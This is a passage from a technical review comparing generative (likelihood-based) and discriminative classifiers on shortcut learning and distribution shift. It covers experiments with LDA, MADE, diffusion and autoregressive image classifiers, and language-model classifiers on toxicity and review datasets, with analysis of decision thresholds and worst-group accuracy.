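Li and colleagues varied the size of the shortcut B and the variance of the noise, while fixing the number of training examples at 32 and the number of features at 1,024. They coloured a map of these combinations to show which classifier did better on ordinary test data and which did better under shift. They called the result a generalization phase diagram, after the charts that show whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at a given temperature and pressure.

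When the noise was strong, LDA usually did better than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data, because logistic regression overfitted to the noise. Logistic regression did better on both when the noise was weak. At intermediate noise levels, where the spurious feature was strong enough for logistic regression to do better on ordinary data, LDA still did better on shifted data. It was extremely rare for LDA to do better only on ordinary data. As the core feature became less reliable, LDA relied more on the spurious and noise features.

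The size of the shortcut matters because logistic regression keeps its weights small, and a larger feature produces a larger score for the same weight. In the simplified max-margin calculation with 30 examples and strong noise, tripling B raises the shortcut's contribution to the score from 0.8 to 5.7 times that of the core feature. LDA divides by the variance, so with enough data the shortcut contributes 4.4 nats at any size. Rescaling the features before training would therefore change what logistic regression learns but, with enough data, not what LDA learns.

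Li and colleagues conclude that neither classifier is better everywhere, even in this simple setting. They add that B and the noise variance have no upper limit, so likelihood-based classifiers should do comparatively better as shortcuts or noise get stronger. That is a reasonable reading of the diagrams, but it doesn't show that real datasets tend to have such strong shortcuts or noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that both quantities are hard to map onto real images or text. They assigned five real benchmarks to phases based on which classifier had won on each, so the diagrams describe those results but did not predict them.

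### A density model that relies on the shortcut

*Chroma-VAE* had already reported in 2022 that generative models alone do not prevent shortcut learning. It found that these models tend to encode shortcuts using very little information, and proposed isolating the shortcut in a small part of the model's internal representation.

Kasa and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with neural networks instead of linear methods. They object to comparing LDA with logistic regression because the two differ in how they estimate their weights as well as in what they model, so either could explain a difference in results. LDA calculates its weights with an exact formula and assumes Gaussian data, which gives it an advantage when the data are Gaussian. Logistic regression has to find its weights by repeated adjustment and may end up with a poor boundary when there are many features and few examples.

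The objection is partly right, because the core and noise features match LDA's assumptions exactly, which must help. But the spurious feature violates those assumptions, and the hand calculation shows that this hurts LDA. Attributing logistic regression's boundary to poor convergence is also misleading. On separable data, training approaches the max-margin solution if it runs long enough, so the discriminative objective itself can lead the model to rely on the shortcut.

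For their own comparison, Kasa and colleagues used a density model called MADE. In *MADE* (2015), Germain, Gregor and colleagues took an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and masked some of its connections so that each output depends only on earlier inputs. The network can then predict every feature from the ones before it in a single pass. Kasa and colleagues also gave it the label, and had it output a mean and a standard deviation for each feature:

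log p(x|y) = Σᵢ log N(xᵢ; mean μᵢ, standard deviation sᵢ), where μᵢ and sᵢ depend on x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ and y

The discriminative classifier was an ordinary feed-forward network. Both it and MADE had two hidden layers of 128 units and used the same optimiser, batch size and stopping rule. In the main configuration, with two noise features, MADE had 18,440 parameters and the discriminative classifier had 17,410.

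The data were constructed in the usual way with a 90% shortcut, except that the spurious feature was noisy, with values clustered around two points. The spurious feature was removed at test time to check for shortcut reliance. Worst-group accuracy was also measured.

The discriminative network learned a nearly straight boundary that followed the core feature. MADE's boundary was curved and distorted towards the majority, and it failed completely without the spurious feature. The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy at every amount of training data tested. Making the core feature more informative improved the discriminative network but hardly changed MADE. Adding up to 64 noise features reduced MADE to nearly random performance, while the discriminative network got only a little worse. With 64 noise features, MADE had 42,372 parameters and the discriminative network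 had 25,346, so a shortage of parameters is unlikely to explain MADE's poor performance.

They repeated the experiment with two small transformers that treat each feature as a token. The discriminative one could attend to all features at once and fed their average to a classification layer. The likelihood-based one predicted each feature from the label and the earlier features, again with Gaussian outputs. The discriminative transformer had consistently higher worst-group accuracy.

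Kasa and colleagues attribute these results to having to model the whole input, including irrelevant features. They add that a density model heavily penalises examples that look unlike most of their class.

### Why the two experiments disagree

That explanation can't be complete, because LDA also models the whole input and did well in Li and colleagues' main experiment. The two papers differ in several ways, and neither tested the other's classifiers on its own data, so what follows is inferred from their set-ups.

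One possible cause is the shape of MADE's outputs. Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray (2017), in *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation*, point out that a model with a single Gaussian per feature can give each prediction only one peak. They give an example of a curved density that such a model can represent perfectly if it predicts the two variables in one order, but not in the other. No order would help with Kasa and colleagues' data. Once the label is known, the other features don't help predict which of two clusters the spurious feature will fall in, so its distribution always has two peaks.

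MADE can at best fit one bell curve across both peaks, as LDA does. The other features are all Gaussian, so with unlimited data and perfect training, MADE would make the same decisions as LDA on this dataset and overcount the shortcut in the same way. The penalty on unusual examples that Kasa and colleagues describe is real, but part of it comes from the Gaussian outputs. A model with two peaks would penalize a minority example only as much as its rarity justifies. The transformer experiment doesn't resolve this, because the likelihood-based transformer also had Gaussian outputs.

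If the two likelihood-based classifiers are so similar in the limit, the reliability of the core feature matters. Kasa and colleagues varied how far its class means were from zero, using distances between 0.25 and 1.25. If its standard deviation were 1, for example, the core feature alone would classify between 60% and 89% of cases correctly, making it less reliable than the 90% shortcut. Li and colleagues' results imply that LDA would do badly on such data. Their core feature classified practically every case correctly at σ = 0.15 and about 95% at σ = 0.6, where LDA was already losing.

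Noise and sample size probably matter too. In Li and colleagues' experiment, logistic regression could use about a thousand noise features to memorise examples, and it did badly until it had thousands of examples to train on. Kasa and colleagues used only 2 to 64 noise features, which give a discriminative classifier far less opportunity to memorise, so their experiment may not have exposed the weakness that LDA avoids. The discriminative classifier also does better in Li and colleagues' diagrams when there is little noise, although they varied the variance of the noise rather than the number of noise features.

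Adding noise features harmed MADE more than it should harm a well-trained density model, in which such features are equally likely under both labels and cancel out. A more informative core feature also reduced MADE's errors less than expected, given that it reduces LDA's errors a great deal in the hand calculation. Both results suggest that MADE was far from the best fit its outputs allowed.

Small errors could cause this. Suppose MADE's predicted mean for each of 64 noise features differs between the labels by 0.3 standard deviations, when the true difference is zero. Each feature then adds a random error of about 0.3 nats, and the combined error is about 2.4 nats, more than the evidence a 90% shortcut provides. The stopping rule may have made this worse, because training ended when accuracy on held-out data stopped improving, and a density model may reach that point by using the shortcut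 before it has modelled the other features well. If so, the experiment shows that density models are hard to train, but not that a well-fitted one tends to rely on shortcuts.

A more direct test would give MADE two-peaked outputs and run it on both datasets. Existing methods make this possible. Papamakarios and colleagues mention earlier models that predict each feature with a mixture of Gaussians, and they showed that a stack of five MADEs can learn distributions with several peaks. If the gap between MADE and the discriminative network closed, the Gaussian outputs would be the cause. If it remained, the likelihood objective or its training would be the more likely cause.

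Text classifiers don't have the single-peak problem in this form, because a language model assigns a separate probability to every possible next token and can represent a feature that takes one value 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The Gaussian assumption therefore can't explain why Kasa and colleagues saw the same weakness in text, where Li and colleagues again reported the opposite.

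## Do likelihood-based classifiers hold up better on images?

For real images, researchers replace the simple density models of the artificial experiments with diffusion models, which can represent much more complicated distributions. Li and colleagues found that classifiers built this way did better on shifted data than discriminative networks trained from scratch on all four image benchmarks they tested. Later experiments reproduced part of this advantage but raised doubts about whether it comes from modelling the likelihood.

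### How a diffusion model classifies

The network in a diffusion model takes a noisy picture, the noise level and a label, and predicts the noise. Classifying a new picture x takes four steps:

1. Draw random noise ε and a noise level t, and mix them with the picture: x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε. The number ᾱ_t is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is almost nothing else.
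2. Run the network on x_t once for each label y, and record the squared error of its noise prediction, ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖².
3. Repeat with new draws and average the errors for each label.
4. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

The correct label should help the network recover the image under the noise. Suppose three draws of noise give errors of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 under "waterbird" and 0.31, 0.12 and 0.05 under "landbird" (invented figures). The averages are 0.15 and 0.16, so the classifier chooses "waterbird". The errors vary sixfold between draws but hardly change with the label. If each label had separate draws, the label that got the easier noise would often win, so Li and colleagues use the same draws for every label.

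The average error is only loosely a likelihood. With a particular weight for each noise level, it gives a lower bound on log p(x|y), but diffusion classifiers usually weight all levels equally because this works better. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) compares the two weightings on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. One diffusion model classified 75.1% of the photographs correctly with equal weights and 66.3% with the weights that give the bound. The more accurate version therefore departs from Bayes' rule. It also makes priors awkward to use. The equally weighted error is not measured in nats, so it is unclear how much a prior of 1 in 1,000 should change it.

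The method is very slow. On benchmarks with two labels, Li and colleagues used 100 draws per label, or 200 passes through the network, where a discriminative classifier needs one. On FMoW, which has 62 categories, they used 100 draws for every category and 400 more for each of the five best, or about 8,200 passes. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) found that a diffusion classifier needed about 415,000 billion operations per picture on a task with 100 categories, compared with 4.1 billion for a ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network. Li and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to be practical.

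### First results on ImageNet

The algorithm comes from *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023), by Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues. They report that diffusion models trained only on ImageNet were competitive with discriminative classifiers. On the ImageNet-A test set, these models were also the first to show substantial effective robustness without extra training data.

ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so ResNets are bound to do badly on it. A ResNet-50 got none of them right in experiments by Sudakov and colleagues. When Chen and colleagues compared models on 100 categories, the diffusion classifier scored 16.2% on ImageNet-A, against 2.0% to 6.8% for four ResNets. But two of the three vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, scored 18.0% and 21.7%, and they were also trained on ImageNet.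 Some of the early advantage was probably due to a weakness specific to ResNets.

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024) tested whether these classifiers rely more on shape or texture. The test images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. Imagen, a text-to-image diffusion model from Google, had a record shape bias of 99%. The paper also reported near human-level accuracy on shifted images and errors similar to people's.

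That study could not separate the effect of the method from that of the training data, since text-to-image models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures. Li and colleagues raise this objection and add that training to remove noise may itself make a model less sensitive to corrupted images. Shape bias is also a narrow measure, because a preference for shape over texture doesn't show that a classifier would ignore other misleading cues, such as the water behind a waterbird.

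### Training both kinds from scratch

To make the comparison fairer, Li and colleagues trained all their classifiers from scratch on each benchmark. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, Camelyon17 and FMoW. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person in a photograph is blond, and very few of the blond people are men. Camelyon17, the tumour detection task from *WILDS*, has training slides from three hospitals and test slides from a fourth. FMoW consists of satellite images. Its test images come from later years than its training images, and accuracy is measured in the region of the world where the classifier is least accurate.

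They assumed that a developer doesn't know which shift is coming, so they chose settings and stopping points by accuracy on held-out data like the training data, giving each label equal weight. The discriminative networks were ResNets of three sizes, each trained with 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The diffusion models used the default settings for generating images.

Li and colleagues also tried three discriminative methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts without using group labels. One trains a network, then trains a second with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. Another samples every label equally often.

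| Benchmark | Standard training: original data | Standard training: shifted data | Best of the three other methods: shifted data | Diffusion classifier: original data | Diffusion classifier: shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |

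For Waterbirds and CelebA, "shifted" means worst-group accuracy. The standard Waterbirds network scored below chance on its worst group, so it must have classified many of those birds by their background. The diffusion classifier largely avoided this. On CelebA, however, a discriminative network trained with equally sampled labels has almost the same worst-group accuracy as the diffusion classifier and uses a tiny fraction of the compute.

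Li and colleagues then plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on original data to look for effective robustness. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the diffusion classifiers lie on the same line as the discriminative ones, so they are better models overall but not unusually robust. On FMoW they lose 27 points of accuracy under the shift, compared with about 24 for standard networks. They do show effective robustness on CelebA and may show it on Camelyon17, though the Camelyon17 results are noisy. Li and colleagues also found effective robustness on Living-17 and Entity-30, and it was much stronger on Entity-30.

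A weakness of these plots is that the diffusion points for each benchmark are successive checkpoints of a single training run, whereas each discriminative point comes from a separate run. Another diffusion run might have followed a different path, and the plots don't show how much runs vary.

Li and colleagues also had the CelebA model generate images at successive checkpoints from the same starting noise. Blond men became more likely as training went on, which they interpret as the model learning a weaker link between hair colour and gender. But *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) points out that ordinary conditional training fits the training distribution and therefore memorises its spurious correlations. A diffusion model may exaggerate the rarity of blond men early in training and correct this later, but a perfect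 fit would still make them as rare as they are in the training data. If the classifier labels blond men correctly, it is because the evidence from their hair outweighs the evidence from their gender.

### Model size, pretraining and group labels

The diffusion network has 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 has 26 million. To check whether size explains the results, Li and colleagues compared ResNets of different sizes. Larger ones did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW only the first increase in size helped. The researchers conclude that size is not responsible, but the largest model they tested, ResNet-152, has only about 60 million parameters, so most of the gap remains untested. Larger diffusion classifiers are not reliably better either. On Camelyon17, a small one did significantly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large.

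The diffusion classifier was not trained entirely from scratch, because it relies on an autoencoder that had already learned from other images. The autoencoder compresses each 256-by-256-pixel picture into a 32-by-32 grid with four numbers per cell, and the diffusion model works on that grid. Li and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a simple linear compression computed separately on each dataset. Accuracy at the new hospital in Camelyon17 rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, and CelebA also improved, so they found no consistent benefit from the pretrained autoencoder. But worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. The autoencoder therefore accounts for about 18 of the 47 points by which the diffusion classifier beat standard training on Waterbirds, the most striking of the four results.

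Developers rarely train image classifiers from scratch, so pretrained networks are a more realistic comparison. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA. It did better than one trained from scratch but did not come much closer to the diffusion classifier's effective robustness. On Waterbirds, by contrast, a pretrained ResNet-50 with standard training reached 60.0% worst-group accuracy in the original experiments by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues. That is nearly twice the 32.2% reached by training from scratch and about level with the diffusion classifier without its pretrained autoencoder.

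Group labels help discriminative networks further. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues also trained the pretrained network to reduce the loss on whichever group was doing worst, with strong regularisation to stop it memorising. It reached about 85% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and about 87% on that of CelebA, higher than the diffusion classifiers. This method looks like the better choice when developers know the spurious feature in advance and can label it in the training data, so the case for a likelihood-based classifier is strongest when nobody knows what the spurious features are.

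### A second comparison, at similar sizes

Sudakov and colleagues provide a better test of model size. They trained vision transformers and diffusion transformers of comparable sizes from scratch on three of the same benchmarks, and selected models in the same way as Li and colleagues. They also tested RandAR, an autoregressive model that turns a picture into 256 tokens and predicts them one at a time, as a language model does with text, but in any order. For each label, the RandAR classifier averages the log-likelihood over 20 random orders, and it chooses the label with the highest average. It was up to 25 times faster than the diffusion classifier.

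Their results for the larger models were:

| Accuracy on shifted data | Vision transformer, standard training | Vision transformer, labels sampled equally | Diffusion transformer | RandAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 35.9% | 45.3% | 59.6% | 63.9% |
| FMoW | 14.0% | 13.0% | 27.4% | 27.3% |
| Camelyon17 | 53.8% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 76.3% |

The diffusion classifier kept its advantage on CelebA and FMoW, so size alone probably doesn't explain it. On Camelyon17 the advantage disappeared. The diffusion transformer was right 99.5% of the time on slides from the training hospitals but little better than chance on slides from the new hospital. A vision transformer with a loss designed to discourage shortcuts reached 67.7%.

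The vision transformers were weak baselines, however, probably because they need a lot of data. On the original FMoW data, the larger transformer with standard training scored 30.4%, while the ResNets of Li and colleagues scored 51.1%. Those ResNets also scored 27.5% on the shifted FMoW data, about the same as both generative models here. On CelebA, their ResNet with equally sampled labels scored 68.9%, higher than any model in this table. These comparisons are rough because the two groups trained their models differently, but the choice of discriminative network seems to matter about as much as the choice between a discriminative and a generative model.

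Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers That Provide Explainability and Uncertainty for Free*, found diffusion classifiers competitive with leading discriminative ones on chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions, both when trained from scratch and when built on general-purpose foundation models. But a model can be competitive on familiar data and fail at a new hospital, as the diffusion transformer did on Camelyon17, which is a reason for caution about medical uses in general.

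### Likelihood or denoising?

Chen and colleagues tested whether the robustness of diffusion classifiers extends to other models of p(x|y). They used a visual autoregressive model, which predicts a coarse version of a picture, then finer ones, and gives a likelihood in a single pass. After they fine-tuned it and made its scores less sensitive to tiny changes in the picture, it correctly sorted 89.3% of ordinary photographs into 100 categories. The diffusion classifier got 90.3% but took 89 times as much computation.

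On drawings of the same objects, however, the autoregressive classifier scored only 34.0%, compared with 53.7% for the diffusion classifier and 45.5% for a ResNet-50. The original autoregressive model reached only 36.0%, so fine-tuning was not the main reason for the low score. On the other shifts, the autoregressive classifier beat ResNets on ImageNet-A but otherwise showed no clear advantage over discriminative networks. Chen and colleagues suggest that diffusion classifiers are robust because they are trained on noisy images, not because they model p(x|y). They tested only ten pictures per category on each shift, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap on drawings.

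RandAR complicates this explanation because it is autoregressive but did better on drawings than a diffusion transformer. Sudakov and colleagues report that the largest RandAR scored 45.9% on the full set of 1,000 categories, against 36.7% for the largest diffusion transformer. A smaller RandAR scored about 41% with or without noise added to its training pictures, so the noise does not explain the result either.

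The order in which the model predicted tokens mattered more. When Sudakov and colleagues trained the same architecture to predict tokens only row by row, its accuracy was 30.1% on drawings, and 50.1% instead of 76.3% at the new hospital in Camelyon17. Both versions model the whole picture given the label, so modelling the whole input can't be enough for robustness. A network that predicts tokens in random order must fill in a picture from arbitrary fragments. Sudakov and colleagues show that its training objective is equivalent, on average, to that of a diffusion model that hides tokens instead of adding noise. This suggests a broader version of Chen and colleagues' explanation, in which robustness comes from learning to restore pictures from many kinds of incomplete information. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the random-order model was also more accurate on ordinary photographs,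 and the row-by-row model did better on ImageNet-A.

If this explanation is right, a discriminative model might gain similar robustness from features learned without labels. Sudakov and colleagues compared RandAR with DINOv2, which learns features from unlabelled pictures. A linear layer is then trained on those features to predict the labels. Both models were trained only on ImageNet. The largest RandAR was slightly less accurate than DINOv2 on ordinary photographs (81.3% against 82.7%) but clearly better on drawings (45.9% against 35.4%) and on pictures with added noise (65.2% against 50.0%). DINOv2 did better on ImageNet-A (34.5% against 23.3%) and on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints (45.5% against 39.7%). The better choice between them therefore depends on which shift a developer expects.

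## Does the advantage carry over to text?

Text allows a cleaner comparison than images. A language model gives the exact log-probability of a text under each label, so researchers don't have to approximate it with a denoising error. They can also turn the same network from a discriminative classifier into a generative one by moving the label token, so the two don't differ in size or architecture. But the two groups that tested these classifiers on CivilComments disagree about which kind is more robust.

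### Moving the label token

In the likelihood-based version, the label comes before the text. Take the comment "What a clown", with invented figures. The model gives the three words log-probabilities of −5.1, −2.0 and −6.0 after the "toxic" token, and −5.0, −2.0 and −8.5 after the "harmless" token. The sums are −13.1 and −15.5, so the comment's log-likelihood is 2.4 nats higher under "toxic". If both labels are equally common, the probability of toxicity is 92%. If only 11.4% of comments are toxic, the log-odds drop by 2.05 nats and the probability falls to 59%.

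The pseudo-generative version, which puts the label last, needs no separate prior because it learns how common each label is from the training data. It also needs only one pass. Kasa and colleagues note that the label-first version can run its passes in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

### Two sets of results

CivilComments has about 269,000 training comments and 134,000 test comments. *WILDS* defines the dataset's groups by eight identities, such as "female" or "Muslim". According to *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), the comments that mention each identity form two groups, one toxic and one non-toxic, and the worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the 16 groups.

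Li and colleagues trained all their models from scratch. The three decoders in this table, which read from left to right, are the matched models from the label-position test described earlier. The encoders read in both directions:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, discriminative: p(y\|x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Decoder, label last: p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
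| Decoder, label first: p(x\|y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Encoder, standard training | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Encoder, labels sampled equally | 90.1% | 58.1% |

The encoder with standard training scores 18 points higher than the discriminative decoder on the worst group, so architecture matters a lot, as does the position of the label. The likelihood-based classifier scores only 3 points higher on the worst group than the encoder trained on both labels equally often, and it scores 10 points lower overall. Koh and colleagues reached 69.2% on the worst group with a pretrained discriminative network just by giving the two labels equal weight in training.

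In 2026, Kasa and colleagues reported nearly the opposite ranking. They compared BERT, a well-known encoder, with GPT-2, an early left-to-right language model. They trained both from scratch in three sizes and also fine-tuned pretrained versions:

| Worst-group accuracy | 6 layers | 12 layers | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label first | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
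| GPT-2, label last | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Masked language model, label last | 48.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |

The likelihood-based GPT-2 performs worst in every column. Its overall accuracy is between 88% and 90%, compared with 92% to 93% for the other models. The label-last GPT-2 did much better here than in Li and colleagues' experiment, so the two studies' results also conflict for that model.

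### The decision threshold

The smallest models in the 2026 study help explain the conflict. With one layer, the likelihood-based GPT-2 had an overall accuracy of 88.6% and a worst-group accuracy of zero, which Kasa and colleagues describe as complete failure on the hardest subgroup. If 11.4% of the comments were toxic, a program that labelled every comment "non-toxic" would get the same two figures, as well as the reported weighted F1 of 0.833. (Weighted F1 combines precision and recall for each label, then averages the results according to how common the labels are.) The model was therefore almost certainly giving every comment the same answer, in which case it failed to detect toxicity but can't have used identity as a shortcut.

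If 11.4% of the comments are toxic, a program that never flags anything would be 88.6% accurate, while Li and colleagues' likelihood-based classifier has an overall accuracy of 79.8%. The classifier mislabels 20.2% of all comments, so even if it missed every toxic one, it would still wrongly flag about 10% of the non-toxic ones, and it probably flags far more.

Changing a classifier's threshold can trade one kind of error for the other without changing the features it has learned. In an invented example, a classifier's scores for toxic and non-toxic comments follow bell curves two standard deviations apart. If it flags comments with at least a 63% probability of being toxic, it catches 38% of toxic comments, and its overall accuracy is 92%. If the threshold is lowered to 39%, it catches 58% of toxic comments, and its accuracy is still 92%. At a threshold of 11.4%, it catches 84% of them,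 but its accuracy falls to 84%.

This matters because the worst group is often a toxic one, so a low threshold can raise worst-group accuracy even if the classifier relies on identity as much as before. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, showed how large this effect can be by multiplying each label's score by a constant chosen on validation data with group labels. On CelebA, this raised a standard network's worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 82.8% with no further training.

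Li and colleagues' classifier probably had such a low threshold. They choose the label under which the text has the lowest loss, which amounts to assuming that both labels are equally common, although their general algorithm includes the prior. If the likelihoods are well estimated, leaving out the prior means flagging every comment whose true probability of being toxic is above 11.4%. That would explain both the low overall accuracy and the high worst-group accuracy. This explanation isn't certain, because the log-likelihoods of a long comment under the two labels may differ by tens of nats, and a prior of 2 nats would then change few decisions. In that case, the low overall accuracy would come mainly from a poor model of the text.

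Li and colleagues also plotted overall accuracy against worst-group accuracy for many training runs and found effective robustness on CivilComments. But lowering the threshold of an ordinary discriminative model would also move the model above the line on such a plot. Their matched comparison of decoders has the same threshold problem, which weakens the evidence that label-first training learns better features.

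The 2026 results have the opposite problem. Kasa and colleagues state that they assumed equal priors, but the formula they give also adds the log-probability of the label token, which would bring in a learned prior. Their reported scores suggest that the models flagged too few comments. If 11.4% of the comments are toxic, accuracy and weighted F1 together determine how many toxic comments a model caught. For the 12-layer models, this gives:

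| Model | Toxic comments caught (calculated) | Worst-group accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | about 50% | 42.2% | 8 points |
| GPT-2, label first | about 43% | 36.7% | 6 points |
| GPT-2, label last | about 60% | 54.0% | 6 points |
| Masked language model, label last | about 60% | 44.2% | 16 points |

The calculated figures are uncertain by 2 or 3 points because the published scores are rounded. Even so, the likelihood-based GPT-2 seems to do badly on its worst group mainly because it misses more toxic comments of every kind. On toxic comments, its worst group is no further below its average than BERT's is, so these results don't show that it relies more on identity. The masked language model, however, catches as many toxic comments as the label-last GPT-2 but does 10 points worse on its worst group, and a different threshold can't explain that gap.

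### Model selection, groups and a deciding experiment

The two studies also selected and trained their models differently. As with images, Li and colleagues selected models by accuracy with equal weight on each label, which here rewards catching toxic comments. Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which gives 89% of the weight to the non-toxic label. Li and colleagues also searched for training settings that made the text more likely under their likelihood-based model. Kasa and colleagues used a single random seed and the same learning rate for every model. That rate was low and more typical of fine-tuning, so their GPT-2 may have been a poor model of the comments.

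The groups may also differ between papers. Kasa and colleagues list "Jewish" among the eight identities, while *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) lists "other religion". The 2024 paper's experiments use only four groups, based on whether a comment mentions Black identity and whether it is toxic. Worst-group accuracies from different papers are not always comparable, because the minimum over 16 groups can be lower than the minimum over 4.

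The group with the lowest accuracy can also consist of non-toxic comments. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), one model had its lowest accuracy, 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black identity. This could easily happen with a classifier that flags many comments. Li and colleagues report the lowest accuracy but not which group it belongs to. If that group is non-toxic, the model has started to flag harmless comments about some group of people, which a moderator would want to know.

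To settle the disagreement, researchers could train the same decoder in all three ways (discriminative, label first and label last), using several seeds and the same 16 groups. They could then vary each model's decision threshold by adding a range of constants to its log-odds, and plot worst-group accuracy against overall accuracy, as Seo and Han recommend. If the likelihood-based curve were higher at the same overall accuracy, Li and colleagues would be right about robustness. If the curves coincided, the difference would come from the threshold. Comparing how often a model detects toxic comments about different identities, at the same overall detection rate, would also show whether it relies on identity. Both research teams could do much of this with their existing models, because changing the threshold needs no retraining.

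### A style cue in film reviews

Another result from the 2026 study comes from SST-2, a dataset with nearly equal numbers of positive and negative film reviews, so label frequencies can't explain it. Kasa and colleagues had a language model rewrite the reviews in two styles. In the most extreme training set, 90% of the reviews had the style matched to their sentiment, slang for positive and Shakespearean for negative. At test time they assigned the styles at random and measured accuracy for each of the four combinations of style and sentiment.

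With the 90% correlation, the likelihood-based GPT-2 had a worst-group accuracy near zero, while BERT had about 27%. Both had an overall accuracy of about 90%. This figure must come from reviews in which style still matched sentiment 90% of the time, because if the worst group made up a quarter of the reviews, failing on all of it would limit overall accuracy to 75%. A classifier that used only style would also be right 90% of the time and fail on all the exceptions. GPT-2 apparently relied almost entirely on style, and BERT relied on it only a little less.

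Kasa and colleagues consider whether GPT-2 might just be bad at Shakespearean English. They argue that this would hurt positive and negative Shakespearean reviews equally, whereas accuracy collapsed specifically where style conflicted with sentiment. However, GPT-2 was already substantially worse than BERT when the styles were split 50/50 and carried no information about sentiment, so shortcuts don't explain the whole gap. The gap widened as the correlation between style and sentiment grew, which is better evidence that GPT-2 relied on style more than BERT did. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so Kasa and colleagues treat the result as supporting evidence and base their causal claim on their artificial data.

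Style may be an especially hard shortcut for likelihood-based classifiers to handle because it affects almost every word. With perfect likelihoods, it should provide at most ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 nats, of evidence, however long the review is. Once the first few words reveal the style, a perfect model predicts that it will continue under either label, so the style of later words adds no evidence. A weaker model might keep using the label to predict style. If this added 0.2 nats per token over a typical 25-token review, style would provide 5 nats in total. Naive Bayes overcounts evidence in the same way. Kasa and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one could do so by measuring how the evidence builds up from word to word.

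### Small training sets, noise and calibration

The broadest comparison on text is the 2025 study by Kasa and colleagues. They trained five kinds of classifier from scratch on nine datasets covering sentiment, news topics, emotions and hate speech. They trained each classifier at three sizes (1, 6 and 12 layers) and on seven amounts of data, from 128 examples to the full dataset. With three random seeds per combination, this made 2,835 runs.

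One of the five was a text diffusion model, which learns to restore hidden tokens. Kasa and colleagues call it generative, but they classify a text by hiding only the label and having the model fill it in. The model therefore estimates p(y|x), as a pseudo-generative classifier does. Of the five, only the label-first language model compares how likely the text is under each label, so the diffusion model's good results aren't evidence for classifying with Bayes' rule.

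With 12 layers, text diffusion and the label-first model both beat the encoder on small training sets, but this advantage was absent with one layer. With 6 layers, text diffusion did best when data were scarce, and the discriminative encoder overtook it as the data grew. On full datasets, the best 12-layer model was the masked language model, which, like the encoder, does not use Bayes' rule. The label-first model generally beat its label-last counterpart on small training sets, and the label-last model generally did better on large ones. This is the pattern Ng and Jordan predicted for simpler classifiers.

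To test noise tolerance, Kasa and colleagues removed random tokens or replaced them with others. This table shows how much of a text they had to change before weighted F1 fell by 10%, so higher is better:

| Model | Tokens removed: 6 layers | Tokens removed: 12 layers | Tokens replaced: 6 layers | Tokens replaced: 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative encoder | 47.8% | 51.1% | 37.8% | 32.2% |
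| Text diffusion | 53.3% | 54.4% | 34.4% | 35.6% |
| Label-first language model | 46.7% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| Label-last language model | 51.1% | 46.7% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| Masked language model | 46.7% | 34.4% | 32.2% | 31.1% |

Text diffusion was the most tolerant at 12 layers, probably because it was trained to restore damaged text. The label-first model was less tolerant than the encoder in all four columns, but it tolerated replaced tokens better than the label-last model did. Kasa and colleagues suggest that this is because the label-first model always starts from a clean label, while the label-last model has to predict the label from damaged text.

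Random noise is a very limited test of robustness. It doesn't favour one label, so a model can tolerate it and still rely on a shortcut. Kasa and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply when the data distribution shifts.

The study also measured calibration, or how closely a model's predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated classifier gives comments an 80% probability of being toxic, about 80% of them are toxic. On a film-review dataset with five levels of sentiment, the discriminative encoder was well calibrated at every training size, while the masked language model needed a lot of data to match it. On small training sets, the 12-layer label-first model was better calibrated than the label-last one on seven of the nine datasets. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and some were worse. The diffusion model's setup gave only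 yes-or-no outputs, so there were no probabilities to check. The encoder therefore looks like the safest choice when a developer needs reliable probabilities, for example to set an alarm threshold.

### Recognising the training data

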